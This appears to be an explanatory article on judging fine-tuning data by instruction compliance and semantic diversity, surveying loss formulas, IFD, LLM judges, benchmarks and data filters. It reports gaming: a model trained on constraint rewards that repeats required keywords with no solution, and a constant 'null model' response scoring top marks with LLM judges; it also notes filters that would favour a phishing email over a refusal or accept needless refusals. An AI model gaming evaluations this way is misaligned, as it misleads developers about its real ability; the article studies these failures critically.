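# Instruction compliance and semantic diversity as measures of fine-tuning data quality

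## What is a fine-tuning training set, and what makes one valuable?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model may follow a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. The developers then train it further on the fine-tuning training set, a much smaller collection of instructions, each paired with a response for the model to imitate. People write some of the responses, and another language model, called the teacher model, often writes the rest. SFT sets the model's tone and format, along with many traits that matter for safety, such as which requests it refuses.

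Training sets run from about a thousand pairs to several million, and developers have to decide which pairs to keep. Two properties often guide them. Instruction compliance is the degree to which a response follows its instruction, including every stated constraint. Semantic diversity is how much the examples in a set differ in meaning and how wide a range of meanings they cover. Both are means to what developers ultimately want, a better model.

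### What training on one example does

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) contains a short instruction and response that would make a good training pair. The instruction asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words under three labels (name, location, year). The response contains only the three labels, filled in with John Gamgee, London and 1876.

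To train on this pair, a program feeds the model the instruction and the response and records, at each token of the response, the probability the model gave to the token that really comes next. It then adjusts the model's weights so that those probabilities rise. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, gives the SFT loss as the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

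$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the response tokens up to position *t*, *T* is the length of the response, and *p*_θ is the probability under the model with weights θ. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unlikely tokens change the weights most. The sum excludes the instruction's tokens because the aim is to train the model to answer instructions, not to write them.

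For agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, the response includes more than the user sees. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) describes training an agent by applying the loss to its reasoning, its tool calls, its visible reply and the token that ends the reply, but not to user messages or tool results.

The formula doesn't include the word limit. A developer may have kept the ice-rink pair because a program counted its words and found fewer than 487, but training also pushes the model toward everything in the response that nobody checked, including its numbered labels, its lack of a greeting, and its use of a dozen words where hundreds were allowed. If the response had given the wrong year, it would still have passed the word count, and training would have made the wrong year more probable in the same way.

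### Training value and its stand-ins

The training value of a set is how much it improves the behaviour of a model trained on it, at a fixed training budget. If *S* is a score on some test, θ₀ the starting model and θ_D the same model after training on set *D*, then

$$V(D) = S(\theta_D) - S(\theta_0)$$

When a developer compares two sets on the same starting model, the second term cancels, so comparing the two trained models is enough. The budget, such as the number of examples or tokens, has to stay fixed, or a set could produce the better model just by being bigger. Value in this sense depends on the starting model and on *S*. A set of a thousand sonnets might raise a score for verse without improving one for arithmetic.

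The direct way to measure a training set's value is to train a model on it and test the result. This is practical for comparing two candidate sets, but not for searching through all the possible ones. Alpaca, a well-known early training set, has 52,000 examples, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 of them has more than 2,000 digits. Scoring the examples one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because what each contributes depends on the other examples in the set, so a model probably learns less from the fortieth request for a pancake recipe than from the first. Developers therefore use proxies, which are quantities they can compute from the data without training a model.

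Suppose one training set holds 1,000 requests for a product description of at most 50 words, and every response stays within the limit. This set scores 100% on compliance but very low on diversity. A second set holds 1,000 varied requests, including condolence letters, database queries and translations, but 400 of the responses break a stated limit. It scores 60% on compliance and high on diversity. These two scores don't determine which set is more valuable. The first set trains a model on only one task, while the second covers many tasks but trains the model to ignore a limit in 40% of its examples.

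Of the two proxies, only diversity is a property of the set as a whole. Compliance is measured for each pair and then averaged over the set. Adding a thousand copies of one compliant example to a fully compliant set keeps it fully compliant but sharply reduces its diversity.

### LIMA and what came after

Much of the interest in small, carefully chosen training sets goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the instructions to vary but the responses to share one style. Their approach rested on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all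 its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA, trained on a thousand carefully prepared examples, to a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. They rated LIMA as good as or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The other models were the versions available in April 2023. The team also read 50 of LIMA's responses closely and found that 6 failed to meet the requirements of the prompt.

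The paper's smaller experiments measure the value of data more directly. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each candidate set, sampled five responses to every test prompt, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples per set, filtering Stack Exchange data for quality raised the score by half a point. The filtered data also beat wikiHow data, which had good responses but only "how to" prompts. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no improvement.

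These comparisons don't fully isolate diversity and quality. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than diversity, as the team acknowledged. The quality filter also removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so length could also explain the difference attributed to quality.

As LIMA's training went on, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange examples got worse, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its responses got better. The researchers therefore chose between versions of the model by hand. Low loss on held-out data is thus not a safe measure of training value. Adding more examples of the kind already in the training set had not improved the model, but adding just 30 multi-turn conversations to the thousand single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

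Later findings are mixed. A survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, said the effects of managing SFT data were still under debate. *LIMI* (2025) extended LIMA's idea to agents and reported a 53.7% improvement over models trained on 10,000 samples, using 128 times fewer samples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), however, concluded that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier work implied.

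*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) provides the most important qualification for compliance. Selected subsets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full data did better than any of them on a test of explicit constraints. According to the paper, this is because following instructions depends more on sufficient coverage than on the quality of each example. LIMA's lesson seems to hold best for style and general helpfulness, and worst for doing precisely what a user asked.

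### Embeddings and LLM judges

Measuring diversity requires a way to compare meanings, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a model produces to represent a text. These numbers serve as coordinates, and the model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues describe a method that identifies semantic duplicates as texts whose embeddings are close together.

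Embeddings capture topic better than detail. Requests for a 50-word and a 500-word summary of the same article will probably have similar embeddings, even though no single response can satisfy both.

Developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses, to assess qualities that no simple program can test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe judges that pick the better of two responses, score a single response, or grade a response against a reference answer. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two similar answers. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20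 when given a reference answer.

Judges have improved since, unevenly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them, including frontier models from early 2026. On questions with objectively right answers, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.875, against 0.309 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

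where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected from luck alone. On open-ended questions, where the standard is human preference, the picture is much less flattering. A judge that matches people 85% of the time there has a kappa of only about 0.48. (The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so some of the drop may come from ties and not from chance.) The old preference for longer answers had nearly vanished in this test. Position still mattered for some judges: the worst, a small model, favoured one position about 69% of the time.

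### The benchmarks that stand in for behaviour

Experiments on training data need a score *S*, and four benchmarks are often used to produce it. Two count satisfied constraints, and two rely on LLM judges.

IFEval, the source of the ice-rink question, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a short program can check. The 25 types of constraint include a word count, a ban on commas, and output entirely in lowercase. Zhou, Lu and colleagues report accuracy per constraint and per prompt, where a response counts only if it meets every constraint. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per constraint and 76.9% per prompt. They also report a looser score, which accepts a response that would pass with its asterisks, first line or last line removed. This avoids failing an answer because it opens with a pleasantry, but it can wrongly pass one that exceeds its word limit.

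IFEval scores the same response the same way every time and doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it can't measure whether the response is any good. As *LIFT* (2026) points out, the score does not reflect the main task at all, and the same is true of IFBench. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, to train a model to satisfy constraints. Given a pricing problem about a flower shop and some required keywords, the model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no solution. That training raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, which does reflect overall quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

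Another weakness of IFEval by 2025 was that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had been training on its 25 types of constraint. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time scored below 50%. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that two open models from 2024 met every constraint in 71% and 81% of prompts from a held-out part of IFEval, but in only 26.5% and 22.5% on IFBench. A good IFEval score may therefore reflect familiarity with a short list of constraints. IFBench remains in use, and Ai2 (2026), the institute behind it, reports that the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis includes it in its overall index of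 model ability. It still covers only what a program can check, so it doesn't measure tone or accuracy.

MT-Bench covers more of what people want from a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 multi-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, maths and roleplay. In one question, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge grades the answers, so a sensible but badly formatted reply and a neat but empty one can both lose marks. With ten questions per category, though, small differences between two training sets are hard to distinguish from noise, and the judge can miss a violated word limit that a program would catch.

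In AlpacaEval, which is larger, the model under test and a baseline model both answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair of answers, and the score is the tested model's expected share of wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They fitted a regression to estimate the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and the same two prompts then gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with the votes of real users.

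Responses can fool a judge in ways other than length. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt reached top scores on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The paper uses IFEval instead for that reason. A constant response would do badly on IFEval because the constraints change from prompt to prompt, but a page of bold keywords might still score well.

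## How is instruction compliance measured in training data?

The kinds of checks IFEval runs on a model's answers also work on the responses in a training set. Developers usually split each instruction into its constraints, test each constraint with a program or an LLM judge, and combine the results into a score for the example. They can average the scores over the set or use them to decide which examples to keep.

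### Splitting an instruction into constraints

In *TCIA*, a method for generating training data, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to separate an instruction's basic request from its constraints. In one example, the basic request is to write an ad for a trip to the Adirondack mountains, and the three constraints are that the ad should cover the activities and scenery there, be concise, and run to fewer than 200 words. Some instructions contain only a basic request, such as one to find the longest string of characters that two texts share.

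The compliance score depends on how finely an instruction is split into constraints, which is partly a matter of choice. For example, an ad that describes the hiking but not the views, and meets every other requirement, satisfies two of the three constraints as Ma and colleagues split them, but three of four if activities and scenery count separately.

The split of an instruction into constraints can also be wrong. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, used GPT-4 to split real requests to AI assistants. They reviewed 302 of the results and had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of them. That version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so newer models probably need less correction. But if a constraint is missing from the list, no later step will check it. Pipelines that add their own constraints to an instruction partly avoid this problem, because they start with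 the list.

### Checking each constraint

One line of code can check an 800-word limit by splitting the response at its spaces and counting the pieces. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such programs for a set of about 22,000 instructions meant for reinforcement learning. They looked through the programs and found almost no errors. Even simple checks can fail in unusual cases, though. One sample program in their prompts tests whether "huge" appears three times by searching for those four letters, so it would also count "hugely".

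Checking tone and content requires a judge, whose accuracy depends a good deal on how developers prompt it. Ferraz and colleagues tested judges on 982 constraints that they had labelled themselves. They measured how well each judge detected violations using F1, which combines the share of violations the judge caught with the share of its reported violations that were real. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5% when it assessed all of an instruction's constraints together and 65.5% when it assessed them one at a time, writing out its reasoning in both cases. Without the reasoning, the one-at-a-time score was 54.8%. Two groups of crowd workers scored 75.9% and 66.9%.

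Plain accuracy would have been misleading here. The responses satisfied 81.4% of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would have been 81.4% accurate without catching any violations. Some of the small open models tested approved nearly everything.

These judges are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between human annotators and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which judged one constraint at a time. The benchmarks *MCJudgeBench* (2026) and *RubricEval* (2026) test judges on individual requirements, and both describe the reliability of such verdicts as underexplored.

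Code and language model judges fail on different kinds of constraints. Peng and colleagues tested how often each could pick the response that better followed an instruction from a pair. When the worse response broke only constraints that code can check, code was correct 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When it broke only constraints that need a judge, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. Some of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring counts ties as errors. The judge did especially badly on length and keywords, perhaps because language models count poorly. Using code for the constraints it can check and the judge for the rest gave the best overall result, 58.1%.

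Checking compliance with code alone would miss most of what users ask for. Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests contain constraints, based on a hand-checked sample of English, non-programming requests that each opened a conversation. An automatic classifier had put the share at 44%. Only 6.3% of the constraints in their benchmark belong to one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appear in the benchmark. For requests without constraints, compliance just means doing the task, and checking that usually requires a judge too.

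In the dataset that Peng and colleagues built, 22.3% of the constraints are checkable by a program and 77.7% are judged. These figures aren't an estimate for real requests, because a model and some scripts wrote the constraints, and the team counted every format constraint as judged. Each instruction has 6.2 constraints on average, so a program would typically test only one or two of them.

### From constraints to a score

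Suppose an instruction has *n* constraints, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the response meets constraint *i* and 0 if it doesn't. There are two common ways to score the example:

$$\text{share met} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \qquad\qquad \text{all-or-nothing} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i$$

A response that meets two of three constraints scores 0.67 when the measure is the share of constraints met, and 0 when the response must meet all of them. On the real requests that Ferraz and colleagues collected, GPT-4 met 91.9% of the constraints but satisfied every constraint in 78.8% of the requests. The gap grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 25% of the time when there are thirteen.

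The all-or-nothing score is closer to what SFT does, since the model learns to imitate the whole response, including any violations. But a response that meets twelve of thirteen constraints gets the same zero as one that meets none, so filtering on this score may discard a lot of nearly perfect data. The share of constraints met is more useful for choosing between several responses to one instruction. However, it weights all constraints equally, so answering in the wrong language lowers the score no more than leaving out a keyword.

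A response can also get partial credit on a single constraint. The programs in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* return a rate between 0 and 1, and its judge gives a score from 1 to 10. Whichever score developers choose, they also have to check whether the response meets the basic request. Otherwise, an answer like the one about the flower shop, which has the keywords but no solution, could get full marks.

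### Compliance filters in practice

*Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoIF, a method that generates and checks its own test programs. Alibaba's Qwen team used it for its Qwen2-Instruct models. AutoIF starts with a short list of handwritten constraints, each containing a single requirement, and has a language model write variations. For each constraint, the model then writes several test programs and test cases. AutoIF keeps a program only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the programs get it right.

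Next, the model translates each surviving program back into words. A second model compares the translation with the original constraint and discards the constraint if the two contradict. This could catch, for example, a program that counts words when the limit was in characters.

The pipeline then attaches the constraints to real user queries, generates responses, and keeps a response if it passes more than half of the programs. The programs all test the same requirement, so this is a majority vote on whether the response meets it. The vote can't correct a misreading that most of the programs share, which is a real risk when one model wrote them all. Finally, the model rates from 1 to 10 how well the constraint, query and response fit together, and the pipeline drops anything below 8. With GPT-4 as the model, 210,000 candidates yielded 25,000 SFT examples. Removing the checks made the trained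 models slightly worse.

TeleAI, a Chinese developer, used a simpler filter for its model TeleChat2.5. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, the team began with a fixed list of checkable constraints. A language model added a random selection of these, usually no more than six, to each seed instruction and recorded their exact values, such as the word limit. Validation scripts written for each type of constraint then used those values to test the response and removed it if it failed. This method doesn't require splitting instructions or writing a new program for each one, so there are fewer places for errors to enter. However, the scripts don't check constraints that require judgment. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the team kept the response that a judge scored highest on fluency, coherence and relevance, but a response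 can meet all three criteria and still break a constraint.

*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took about 30,000 existing instruction-response pairs and looked for requirements that each response already met. Nine programs extracted requirements that code can check, such as length, and a language model proposed ones that need judgment, such as style. An LLM filter then removed the model's proposals that the response did not satisfy. The paper identifies this filter as GPT-4o in its appendix on human evaluation but as DeepSeek-V3 in another appendix.

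Human experts reviewed constraints that this filter had rejected and agreed 90.1% of the time that the responses broke them, so about a tenth of the rejections were mistakes. The 90.1% figure doesn't measure how many violations the filter missed.

The filter also didn't check the responses that ended up in the training set. Guo and colleagues rewrote each instruction to include the constraints, 13.4 on average, and had four models generate new responses. The same models ranked the responses on adherence to the instruction, helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and the top response went into the set. Experts picked the same response 95.7% of the time, but the best of four can still break a constraint. On a test set built from the same data, two of the four models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, met every constraint in only 22.5% and 21.5% of prompts with five constraints, and in 6.0% and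 7.5% of prompts with fifteen, so many of the final training examples probably break at least one.

In TCIA, a judge rates each candidate response from 1 to 5 on general quality, helpfulness, instruction following, uncertainty and truthfulness, and Ma and colleagues keep the one with the highest average. Averaging can favour a polished response that ignores part of the instruction. For example, a response with a 2 for instruction following and a 5 for everything else averages 4.4, so it would beat a response with a 5 for instruction following and a 4 for everything else, which averages 4.2.

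### What a filter's errors cost

Suppose 80% of the 10,000 examples in a training set comply with their instructions. A judge catches 90% of the violations but wrongly rejects 10% of the compliant examples.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Non-compliant | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,400 | 2,600 | 10,000 |

The filter keeps 7,400 examples and raises compliance from 80% to 97.3%, but it also discards 800 compliant examples, four for every violation that remains. These losses may not be random. If the judge tends to misread an unusual format, the filter could remove most examples in that format, making the set less diverse as it becomes more compliant.

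This judge is right 90% of the time, yet only 1,800 of its 2,600 rejections, or 69%, are correct. Experts who reviewed only the rejections, as they did for RECAST, would agree with it 69% of the time. Agreement on rejected items depends heavily on how many of the original examples were violations, so it is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on other data. The compliance rate of the filtered set also depends on that of the original data. If only 30% of the original examples had complied, the same judge would have produced a set that was 79% compliant.

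Errors also build up when a judge assesses constraints separately. If the judge wrongly fails each constraint 10% of the time, independently, a filter that requires a pass on every constraint will reject 47% of responses that correctly follow a six-constraint instruction. Developers who use long lists of constraints therefore need a much more accurate judge or a rule that tolerates an occasional failure.

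### Measures with similar names

Papers in this area use the same words for different quantities. Under IFEval's looser scoring, GPT-4 scores 85.4% per constraint and 79.3% per prompt. Dong and colleagues call the per-constraint score instruction-level accuracy, because IFEval calls each constraint an instruction, while Ferraz and colleagues use nearly the same name for the per-prompt score. "Hard" also has more than one meaning. Peng and colleagues call a constraint hard if a program can check it, but the "hard constraint satisfaction rate" in RECAST is the all-or-nothing score, which also covers judged constraints.

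A more serious confusion concerns Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which developers use to select training examples. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a response follows its instruction. It compares a model's loss on the response when the model sees the instruction with its loss when it doesn't:

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here *L*(*y* | *x*) is the SFT loss on response *y* given instruction *x*, and *L*(*y*) is the same loss without the instruction. Say the instruction asks for a poem about the sea in at most 50 words, and the response is a 45-word poem about the sea. If the instruction makes the poem much easier to predict, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 1.8, the IFD is 1.8/3.0 = 0.6.

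If the response were a recipe for bread instead of the poem, the request for a sea poem would hardly help a model predict it, so the loss might fall only from 2.0 to 1.96, for an IFD of 0.98. The recipe ignores the instruction but gets a higher IFD than the poem. A correct solution to a difficult maths problem could also score 0.98, if the model can't work out the solution from the question. Developers who select for high IFD want examples like the maths solution, which may teach the model something, but they can't distinguish it from the recipe by IFD alone. They often discard examples with values above 1, where the instruction makes the response harder to predict, but this wouldn't remove the recipe.

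A low IFD value doesn't show that a response follows its instruction either. A 60-word poem about the sea would probably have nearly the same IFD as the 45-word one, even though it breaks the 50-word limit. IFD also depends on the model used to compute it, while a poem's word count does not. Other easily computed scores can miss violations too. The similarity between the instruction's and response's embeddings mostly reflects topic, and a judge may give a well-written response a high overall quality score even if it breaks a constraint.

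### When compliance is hard to define

Some instructions are too vague to judge clearly. One request that Ferraz and colleagues collected asks for a follow-up email with "high complexity and burstiness" that is also as brief as possible. It's unclear how much burstiness is enough, or how short an email can get before it stops being complex. People disagree about such constraints. Agreement between the two groups of crowd workers in the judge test had a kappa of only 0.44, and the researchers had to review 28.3% of the labels again because people or models disagreed. When a judge and a person differ on a constraint like this, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. A developer can make the constraint more specific or leave it out of the score.

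Other instructions can't be satisfied at all. AutoIF pairs constraints with queries at random, which can produce a request for a news article in no more than two words. Dong and colleagues found that a simple model for detecting contradictions struggled with such cases, so they added the rating for how well the parts fit together. In TCIA, a judge rates each new instruction from 1 to 5 for self-consistency, and the pipeline discards low scorers before it generates any responses. Filtering first seems better, because every response to an impossible instruction gets an all-or-nothing score of 0, even though the fault lies in the instruction.

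Measuring compliance favors the wrong responses when a model should refuse a request. If a user asks for a phishing email in under 100 words, a filter that keeps only compliant responses would keep a convincing 90-word email and remove a refusal. Ferraz and colleagues raise a related concern that their own system for correcting responses might put a user's constraints ahead of the developer's safeguards. Developers need to separate out these requests before filtering and judge the responses by whether they refuse appropriately. The TeleChat team screened its responses against a list of sensitive keywords and had people review the ones it flagged.

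Filters that check compliance only with code can accept needless refusals. If a user asks for a birthday message in under 100 words with no commas, the reply "I can't help with that" would pass both checks, even though the request is harmless.

A constraint can apply to every later turn of a conversation. If a user says at the start that all answers should be in French, an English answer four turns later is a violation, but a checker that reads only the latest message will miss it. Much of the work on constraints leaves out later turns. Ferraz and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, and the set that Peng and colleagues built has only single exchanges. Models get worse at following instructions as a conversation goes on. On Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in several languages, Peng and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 82.3% on the first turn, 71.7% on the second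 and 59.3% on the third. If a teacher model declines in the same way, the later turns of a training conversation will contain the most violations.

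## Does compliant training data produce models that follow instructions better?

SFT trains a model to imitate its training responses, so training on responses that follow their instructions should produce a model that follows instructions. A clean test would train the same model twice, with the same instructions and number of examples, and vary only whether the responses comply. Published experiments tend to change several things at once, but together they suggest that checking responses for compliance helps somewhat and that the kinds of constraint in the training set matter more.

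### Training on checked responses

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on data from AutoIF, their pipeline that checks responses with model-written test programs. They tested the fine-tuned model on IFEval and on FollowBench, a benchmark of open-ended constraints that needs an LLM judge.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | IFEval: prompts with every constraint met (looser scoring) | FollowBench: average share of constraints met |
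|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.6% | 52.3% |
| SFT on ShareGPT | 33.5% | 50.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 AutoIF examples, teacher Qwen2-72B | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT on 25,000 AutoIF examples, teacher GPT-4 | 52.9% | 55.1% |

Training on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, lowered the IFEval score by ten points. AutoIF takes its user queries from ShareGPT, but it adds constraints to them and checks the responses. Either change could explain why its data did better. The two AutoIF sets went through the same kinds of check, yet one raised the IFEval score by 0.9 points and the other, which is larger and has a different teacher, raised it by 9.3. Sets that pass the same kinds of check can therefore differ widely in how much they improve the score.

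Dong and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they removed AutoIF's checks for a model trained with SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The model scored 46.6% on IFEval with every check in place and 44.4% with none, compared with 43.6% before either stage of training. Most of this small gain therefore depended on the checks, but the 2.2-point difference is only about 12 of IFEval's 541 prompts. AutoIF also used its test programs to choose the better responses for DPO, so removing the checks on those programs probably damaged the preference pairs as well as the SFT data.

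Stricter checking improved the trained model at one stage of data filtering but eventually hurt it at another. When Dong and colleagues raised the pass rate required at the stage that validates constraints and their test programs, the training set shrank and the model improved. When they raised the pass rate required of responses, the model was best at a threshold of 80% and got worse when a response had to pass every program. They attribute this to a trade-off between quality and quantity. Another possible reason is that some of the programs are wrong, so requiring a response to pass all of them throws out good responses.

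Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on their 30,000 RECAST examples and, separately, on eight other datasets. The most informative comparison is with Tülu 3 Persona IF, because they built RECAST from it. On IFEval, Llama scored 76.3% when trained on RECAST and 73.9% when trained on Persona IF, while Qwen scored 73.4% and 73.9%. On FollowBench, scored all-or-nothing, training on RECAST gave higher scores by 1.7 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

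In the RECAST paper's own test, the RECAST models met every constraint on fifteen-constraint prompts in 4.0% (Llama) and 6.5% (Qwen) of cases, compared with 2.5% and 1.5% for the models trained on Persona IF. On five-constraint prompts, the RECAST models did worse, at 18.5% and 14.5% compared with 19.5% for both Persona IF models. Training on instructions with 13 constraints each seems to have helped with long lists of constraints but not with short ones.

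Many of RECAST's training examples probably break a constraint, which makes it weaker evidence for verification. The models still improved on long lists, so a training set doesn't have to be fully compliant to be useful. The gap between these two sets is much smaller than the gap between either one and ordinary conversation. Llama trained on ShareGPT scored 46.4% on IFEval, nearly 30 points lower than with either set.

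Training on RECAST may also reduce general ability. Guo and colleagues report no such loss, but after SFT alone the RECAST models averaged 32.1% and 35.0% on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 33.7% and 37.6% for the Persona IF models. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT made up the difference.

### An automated search that blamed unverified data

*Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system in which LLM agents plan a fine-tuning run, carry it out, review the result and record lessons for later tasks. In one search, SAGE ran 20 experiments to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFEval, and the best raised its score from 38.8% to 62.1%. One lesson the agents recorded was that unverified SFT data was associated with weaker constraint learning, particularly when the data contained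 many violations or repeated patterns. They attributed this to SFT tracking the distribution of the training data, which can amplify whatever patterns the data contains.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the system a new task, IFBench, on which the same model started at 17.0%. When the planning agent could use its recorded lessons, it had all the training data verified with code, and the model reached 29.0% in the first round and 42.0% by the third. Without the lessons, the model scored 14.7% in the first round and peaked at 24.0%.

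The two runs differed in more than verification. Both used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but the run with lessons used IFBench's own library of constraint checkers for its reward, and later added training data for rare constraint types. The run without lessons used datasets that shared no constraint types with IFBench. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not isolate verification as the sole cause, and the difference in constraint types seems at least as likely an explanation. IFBench is also meant to test models on constraint types that are new to them, but training with its checkers had already exposed the model to those types.

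Results also varied widely between runs. Three first-round attempts with the lessons scored 29.0%, 25.0% and 19.3%, while three without them scored 15.3%, 19.3% and 14.7%. The average was higher with the lessons, but the worst run with them tied the best run without them. The recorded lesson is a plausible hypothesis from many small experiments. The agents stored it as a hypothesis and noted that it may not transfer to other tasks.

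### Instruction following without instructions

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt et al., 2024) reports that pretrained models fine-tuned on responses alone, a method called response tuning, still answered a wide range of requests. The training set contained no instructions for the responses to comply with, so compliant pairs can't be what taught these models to follow instructions.

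They also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task, such as writing poems. When asked for a recipe, those models still wrote one that looked like a recipe and not a poem. In a third experiment, they skipped fine-tuning and combined a pretrained model with a few handwritten rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. That was enough to produce some instruction following.

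A pretrained model probably already connects requests with suitable answers, and SFT probably just makes it more likely to give them, for the most part. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis behind LIMA. It also means that a model's general ability to follow instructions is poor evidence that its training data was compliant, because data with no compliance to measure can produce much of the same behaviour.

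These models did fall short of normally tuned ones. A response-tuned model won about 43% of the time when a judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. Models trained on narrow tasks generally did worse. An and Kim (2024), in *Response Tuning*, however, found response-tuned models about as helpful as normally tuned ones. They could also make such a model refuse unsafe requests by including refusals among the training responses.

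Both papers mainly measured whether the answers were helpful, which is an easier standard than meeting every stated constraint. Response tuning never pairs a word limit with a response that respects it, so a model may learn what "under 50 words" means in pretraining and still write more. Even when trained on ShareGPT conversations, which do contain instructions, Llama failed more than half of IFEval's prompts. Models seem to need very little from the training data to follow instructions in general, but they need examples with constraints to follow constraints precisely.

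### When the full set beats the selected tenth

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tests whether a small, well-chosen part of a training set can replace the whole. Its selection method puts each candidate example into a model's prompt as a demonstration and measures how much that lowers the IFD of five related examples. It then selects the highest-scoring tenth of the data, skipping any example too similar to one already picked.

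On general benchmarks, models trained on the selected tenth of the data usually scored higher than models trained on the full set. Llama-3.1-8B trained on a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's responses, scored 55.2% on grade-school maths problems, against 47.5% after training on the full set. On difficult science questions it scored 59.0%, against 53.0%. Exceptions included a test of hard reasoning tasks, where the model trained on the full set scored 1.6 points higher.

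IFEval gave the opposite result. Each score below is the average of IFEval's strict and looser scores, per prompt and per constraint. The last column covers four existing selection methods that also each chose a tenth of the data.

| Model and training data | Full set | The study's selected tenth | Other selected tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 34.1 to 42.3 |
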